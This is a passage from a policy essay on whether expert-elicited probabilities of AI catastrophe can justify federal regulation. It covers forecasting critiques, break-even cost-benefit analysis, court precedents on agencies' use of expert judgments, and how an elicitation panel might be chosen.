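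The AI Impacts surveys are the best known, but they are much further from structured expert elicitation. AI researchers took about fifteen minutes to answer the whole survey, while each of EPA's fine-particle interviews took eight hours. The large number of respondents makes up for little of this. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, if the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions in 2024 would be worth just under two independent experts, and a panel of nine would be worth 1.8.

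## Whether elicited AI probabilities could support a federal rule

An agency could fix many faults of the AI surveys by running a proper elicitation, with a precise definition of catastrophe, a shared body of evidence and long interviews. Some critics think the resulting probabilities would still be unfit for policy. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, and they have no objection to forecasting AI catastrophe as research, but they oppose governments acting on the numbers.

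### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because restricting the release of AI models burdens people who would have benefited from them, officials owe those people reasons they can examine. A forecaster's probability is such a reason only if something supports it, and Narayanan and Kapoor look for support in past events, in theory and in the forecaster's own judgment.

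Past events support a forecast when there is a reference class, a set of similar cases to count. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimated risk by 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

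Theory can make up for the lack of past cases of some rare disasters. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on future technology and on how governments respond, and nobody has reliable equations for either.

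Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the organizers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the estimates of these two subsets still differed by at least a factor of 100 after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

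Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best record on other questions would not tell officials whom to trust, because a record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. The question is how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better.

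Suppose the judges use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only on the 1 event in 100 whose true probability is below 1 percent. On those events F's expected advantage averages about 0.0025 points, so over all events it is

0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025 points per forecast.

Luck moves the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. Averaging N forecasts divides the variance by N, and the noise shrinks to the size of F's advantage only when

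N = 0.1 / 0.000025² = 160 million.

Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, the number is about a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions, 99 percent of which are not about rare events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed. By rough arithmetic, F would then have a 95 percent chance of the higher score after about 1,100 questions about rare events. Five or six of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 11. A forecasting website could run a test that large, so a general habit of exaggerating small risks is detectable. The test still could not show whether someone exaggerates the risk from AI in particular. The lack of a reference class therefore weakens the AI estimates more than the impossibility of checking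 rare events does.

### The replies

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that officials cannot avoid estimating these risks. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but people interpret the word differently. She also pointed to unprecedented events that forecasters had handled well. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion, when newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. This is fair evidence that a crowd can follow an unusual event as it develops, but those forecasters could watch troops gather at a border, and they learned the answer within weeks.

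Her better argument for regulators is that numbers expose what people disagree about. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack blacked out the country for a day. She gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Then her present estimate must be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times what she said. An interviewer could point this out and ask which of the three numbers she wants to change.

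Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that scoring rules push estimates upward. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster does better to estimate high. They acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer under such a rule is the mean of the forecaster's range. If a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent, the median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 1 in 1,000. A cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, so in this respect the incentive favors the estimate an agency needs.

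A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restricting AI would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but Congress can choose another, and has done so in some environmental laws.

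The strongest evidence for the critics is that people's answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents were not experts, and training would probably shrink the effect. Even so, no one should use a percentage from an AI survey in a rule without checking whether the same people would give a similar answer as odds.

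### Which objections also applied to reactors

Most of these objections would have applied to NUREG-1150. The NRC had no recorded hot-leg ruptures to count. The report's range for early deaths at Surry spanned a factor of several thousand, wider than the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the tournament. No plausible operating record could have shown that a panel had exaggerated a risk of one in a hundred million a year. Critics of the first draft also objected to the choice of experts. A regulator who rejects AI estimates for any of these reasons alone would also have had to reject much of the NRC's work.

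The reactor panels had better theory, though. They could divide an accident into quantities that engineers know how to calculate or measure, and researchers later tested some of the panels' judgments in experiments. Specialists do not agree on the steps that would lead to losing control of a superintelligent AI, or on which present-day experiments would predict them.

AI forecasts also depend on how people react to the danger. Unlike the pipes the NRC regulates, AI companies and governments change their behavior in response to rules. Two experts may both say 5 percent, one assuming strict regulation and the other assuming none. The emissions experts in EPA's climate work faced a similar difficulty, but the analysts told them to include the policies they expected.

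The objections are weaker for narrower dangers. An AI-assisted biological or cyber attack involves steps that specialists have studied for decades, and researchers can measure some of the help AI gives. If an agency followed Morgan's advice to elicit judgments only where experts can make informed predictions, it would start with such attacks and leave out extinction.

### The number a rule needs

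Even a perfectly accurate probability of doom would not tell an agency what a rule is worth. The benefit of a rule depends on the change it causes:

(risk without the rule − risk with the rule) × deaths × value of each avoided death.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks a proposed licensing rule would not change it. Another puts the chance at 1 percent and thinks the rule would cut it to 0.5 percent. The second expert has much more reason to support the rule, despite being less worried about catastrophe.

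Another comment on the essay made this point but went too far in concluding that the probabilities are useless. Analysts of climate change can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they are told, so the commenter saw no clear baseline. OMB's guidance asks for the agency's best forecast of the world without the rule, which would include the safety work that companies would do anyway.

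Valuing extinction creates another difficulty. About 340 million people live in the United States. At $13 million for each avoided death, close to the values federal departments have used recently, the loss of everyone would come to $4.4 quadrillion. A rule that cut the yearly chance of this by one in a million would be worth $4.4 billion a year. An agency could justify almost any cost by claiming a reduction too small for an expert to judge, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager. The $13 million figure also comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, but multiplying it by the whole population gives many times the country's total wealth.

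### An invented rule

The calculation is more manageable for a limited catastrophe. Imagine a rule that requires AI companies to block help with biological weapons, and suppose that an expert panel gives these answers:

- there is a 20 percent chance each year that someone attempts an attack capable of killing 100,000 people;
- without AI, an attempt would have a 0.5 percent chance of success;
- with unrestricted AI, it would have a 1.5 percent chance;
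- the rule would remove half of that rise, leaving a 1 percent chance.

Without the rule, the yearly risk is 0.20 × 0.015 = 0.3 percent. With it, the risk is 0.20 × 0.010 = 0.2 percent. The rule lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the benefit is

0.001 × 100,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion a year.

If one expert thinks the reduction is ten times smaller and another thinks it is ten times larger, the benefit ranges from $130 million to $13 billion. Two experts' final results can differ tenfold without any dramatic disagreement, for example if one expert's answers for the chance of an attempt, the help from AI and the effect of the rule are each a little over twice the other's.

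The method of averaging then matters as much as it did for reactor pipes. The arithmetic mean of $130 million, $1.3 billion and $13 billion is $4.8 billion, and the geometric mean is $1.3 billion. A rule costing $3 billion a year would pass only under the arithmetic mean.

Multiplying the panel's average answers can also give a misleading result if the answers are related. Suppose half the experts put the chance of an attempt at 10 percent and AI's effect on success at 0.5 percentage points, while the other half say 30 percent and 1.5 points. The averages are 20 percent and 1 point, as before. But the first group's answers imply a 0.05-point rise in yearly risk and the second group's a 0.45-point rise, which average 0.25 points instead of 0.20. This raises the rule's benefit by a quarter, to about $1.6 billion. titotal gives a political example of the same mistake. In 2015 Nate Silver gave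 Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages. Surviving one stage probably made Trump more likely to survive the next, so the product was too low. An agency should calculate each expert's result separately before combining them.

### Stating the break-even probability

An agency that does not trust its estimate of the benefit can work backward from the cost. OMB's 2003 guidance recommends this method, called threshold or break-even analysis, when an agency cannot quantify important benefits. If the invented rule costs $900 million a year, it breaks even when it lowers the yearly risk by

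$900 million / (100,000 × $13 million) = 0.00069, or about 0.07 percentage points.

In the example, AI raises the yearly risk by 0.2 points in total, so the rule must remove about a third of that rise. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the attack:

| Deaths in a successful attack | Reduction in yearly risk needed to break even | Share of AI's 0.2-point rise that the rule must remove |
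|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 points | More than all of it |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 35 percent |
| 1 million | 0.007 points | 3.5 percent |

Even if it worked perfectly, the rule could not pay for itself for an attack that kills 10,000 people, but it would need to accomplish very little to do so for one that kills a million. The table shows officials which disagreement to settle without requiring the agency to defend a single estimate of the risk.

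The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used break-even analysis for its 2016 rule on airport body scanners because nobody could say how often terrorists would try to carry explosives onto a plane. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Files Opening Brief in TSA Body Scanner Lawsuit*, the agency found that the scanners would be worth their cost if they saved 20 or 21 lives a year. The institute, which was suing to overturn the rule, replied that scanners lead some travelers to drive instead, and that the extra road deaths would exceed that number even if it had overestimated the switch to driving by a factor of eight.

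The D.C. Circuit denied the petitions in *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017). Posses (2017), in *DC Circ. Rejects Challenges To TSA Body Scanner Rule*, reported that the judges thought the agency had responded adequately to the objections and deferred to its judgment. The court did not publish the decision as a precedent, so the case offers only modest support for the method. The institute's objection would also apply to an AI rule, because a break-even figure has to account for the harm the rule does. If blocking AI answers to dangerous biology questions also slowed work on vaccines, the rule would have to prevent more deaths to break even.

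Break-even analysis still requires experts to judge whether a 35 percent reduction is plausible. But they may find it easier to judge whether a quantity is above or below a stated value than to estimate the quantity themselves, and disagreement among the panel is also useful information for the agency.

### What courts have done with expert judgments

A rule that satisfies OMB can still fail in court if no statute authorizes it, and elicited probabilities cannot supply that authority. Since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic risks from AI, so an agency would have to rely on an older law or wait for a new one.

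Elicited AI probabilities matter when a court considers whether the agency reasoned properly from its evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) notes that courts applying this test are still particularly deferential on scientific and technical questions.

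Some statutes require "substantial evidence" instead. McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, found that judges and scholars disagree about how much stricter this test is, although one federal appeals court has held that it demands closer scrutiny. Congress could write either test into a new AI law, and an agency that relied mainly on elicited numbers would much prefer the more lenient one.

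The court decision closest to elicitation concerns the greater sage-grouse, a western bird. In 2004 the Fish and Wildlife Service asked seven outside scientists when it would become extinct. Each spread 100 points over seven periods, from the next 20 years to more than 200 years away, in effect giving a subjective probability distribution. They saw one another's scores anonymously, discussed them and scored again. The second time, they put 250 of the 700 points, or 36 percent, on extinction within 100 years, and 52 percent for the eastern part of the bird's range.

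The Service then decided not to protect the sage-grouse, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho struck down that decision in *Western Watersheds Project v. United States Forest Service* (2007). The experts had not explained their scores in writing, and the Service had kept no transcript of their two days of discussion. A team of managers who were not sage-grouse experts made the recommendation after the panel had left. The Service's director never discussed the percentages. He reported that two of the seven experts had put most of their points on extinction within 100 years. That count came from a third round of scoring, held after a presentation on conservation plans that he said elsewhere he had not evaluated. In the second round, three experts had put most of their points on extinction within 100 years.

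The panel had also answered a slightly different question from the legal one. The law protects a species as "threatened" if it is likely to be *in danger of* extinction in the foreseeable future, and the Service took "likely" to mean at least 50 percent. The experts had estimated the chance that the bird would actually go extinct. The judge could not say exactly how a 36 percent chance of extinction compared with a 50 percent chance of danger, but he thought they were close enough that the Service had to discuss them. For two other animals, the Service had used a 20 percent chance of extinction within 100 years as the threshold for a threatened species. The agency lost partly because of its weak record and partly because of misconduct by a senior official who had a history of pressuring scientists.

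The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008, partly with the help of a Bayesian network, a model that links causes and effects by probabilities. Opponents objected that the model rested on the input of a single polar bear expert. A district court upheld the listing in 2011, in *In Re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing*, because the Service had admitted the model's weaknesses and limited its reliance on it, and because the opponents had no better science to offer. The Endangered Species Act requires the Service to use the best available data even if they are "quite inconclusive". A statute without that instruction might give an agency less protection.

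The appeals court agreed. Judge Harry Edwards (2013), in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing*, wrote that the Service had used its population models only to confirm "the general direction and magnitude" of trends that other evidence already showed. The opponents did not dispute that the bears depend on sea ice or that the ice was shrinking. An agency could not use this defense for an AI rule whose estimated benefits came almost entirely from an expert panel. The court also let the Service use "likely" in its ordinary sense, without attaching a number. Together, the two cases suggest that an agency may not need a probability, but that if it obtains one, it must explain what it did with it.

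Courts have also let agencies choose between conflicting risk estimates. According to Justia's summary of *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's model of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide and found that EPA had properly considered and rejected an alternative assessment by Texas's environmental agency. But EPA's model drew on data about exposed workers, and an AI panel would have nothing as direct.

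An agency must also disclose its method in time for public comment. McGarity and Wagner describe a case in which EPA used a computer model to refuse a steel company's request to take its waste off the hazardous list. The company won its challenge because EPA had barely mentioned the model beforehand and seemed unwilling to reconsider it. An agency that only publishes a risk estimate usually faces no lawsuit over it. When tobacco companies challenged EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke, an appeals court dismissed the case because the assessment had no direct legal consequences. An agency could therefore publish an AI elicitation as a report, collect criticism for a year or two, and then decide whether to base a rule on it.

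### An elicitation fit for a rule record

These decisions and the earlier federal studies suggest what the record behind an AI rule would need to contain:

- **A question that matches the law.** If the statute asks whether a product poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, the experts should estimate the chance of a stated number of deaths from that product, within stated years.
- **Two written futures.** Every expert should receive the text of the proposed rule and the same description of what companies and governments would do without it, and then estimate the risk in both cases.
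- **Separate steps.** The chance of an attempt, its chance of success, the help from AI and the number of deaths belong to different specialties, and new evidence may change one without affecting the others.
- **Answers in two formats.** Asking for both percentages and odds would show whether an expert's estimate survives a change of wording.
- **Seed questions.** These could cover results due within a year, such as how much an unreleased model helps novices in a controlled laboratory trial. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of extinction, accept that forecasters can earn trust on AI milestones.
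- **Reasons in the experts' own words.** The sage-grouse record had none.
- **The whole calculation.** The agency should publish each expert's result, more than one average and the break-even figure, and ask for comments on the assumptions.
- **A date for repeating it.** AI models change within months, so a final rule that takes three years could rest on judgments about systems that nobody uses any longer.

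Some of the best evidence would be secret. Intelligence agencies know things about would-be attackers that most scientists are not allowed to see, and companies keep their safety tests confidential. An agency could brief panelists who have security clearances, but outsiders would then have trouble checking their reasoning. It may be better to treat the probability of an attempted attack as an assumption, show the rule's benefit at several values of that probability, and elicit only judgments that experts can defend in public.

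### Who counts as an independent expert

The people who know the most about advanced AI often work for the companies that a rule would regulate, and many own shares in them. EPA's task force on elicitation would exclude them for a financial conflict of interest. Excluding them entirely would lose knowledge that nobody else has about unreleased models. The seismic hazard committee's approach is a compromise: company scientists present their evidence and answer questions, while other people assign the probabilities.

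Financial ties are easier to identify than shared beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and that such people can easily conclude that the change might be for the worse. People who work on AI safety mostly chose the subject because it worried them. Forecasting has many enthusiasts in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. None of this shows that their estimates are wrong, and epidemiologists who study air pollution may also have chosen their field because they suspected that it kills people. But EPA's experts had large cohort studies that could change their minds, and AI forecasters have much less evidence to test their beliefs against.

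Opponents of regulation can also have a stake. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's money or computing power may prefer a low estimate, and so may a researcher who has publicly mocked the idea of AI catastrophe for years.

The choice of panel could decide the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussion between worried and skeptical participants, the two groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at about 20 percent and 0.12 percent, respectively. If three members of a nine-person panel gave the worried group's median and six gave the skeptics', the arithmetic mean would be about 6.7 percent. With six worried members and three skeptics, it would be about 13.4 percent. The skeptics' answers hardly affect either mean, so the result depends mostly on how many worried people the agency invites.

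Narrower questions should reduce this problem, since a microbiologist can judge, without having a view on superintelligence, whether a novice could grow a virus. An agency could draw most of its panel from such fields and add a few AI specialists for the steps that require them. It could also ask an outside body, such as the National Academies, to choose members from lists supplied by both supporters and opponents of the rule. If the two groups still disagreed after reading the same evidence, the agency should report their estimates separately and say whether the rule breaks even under each.
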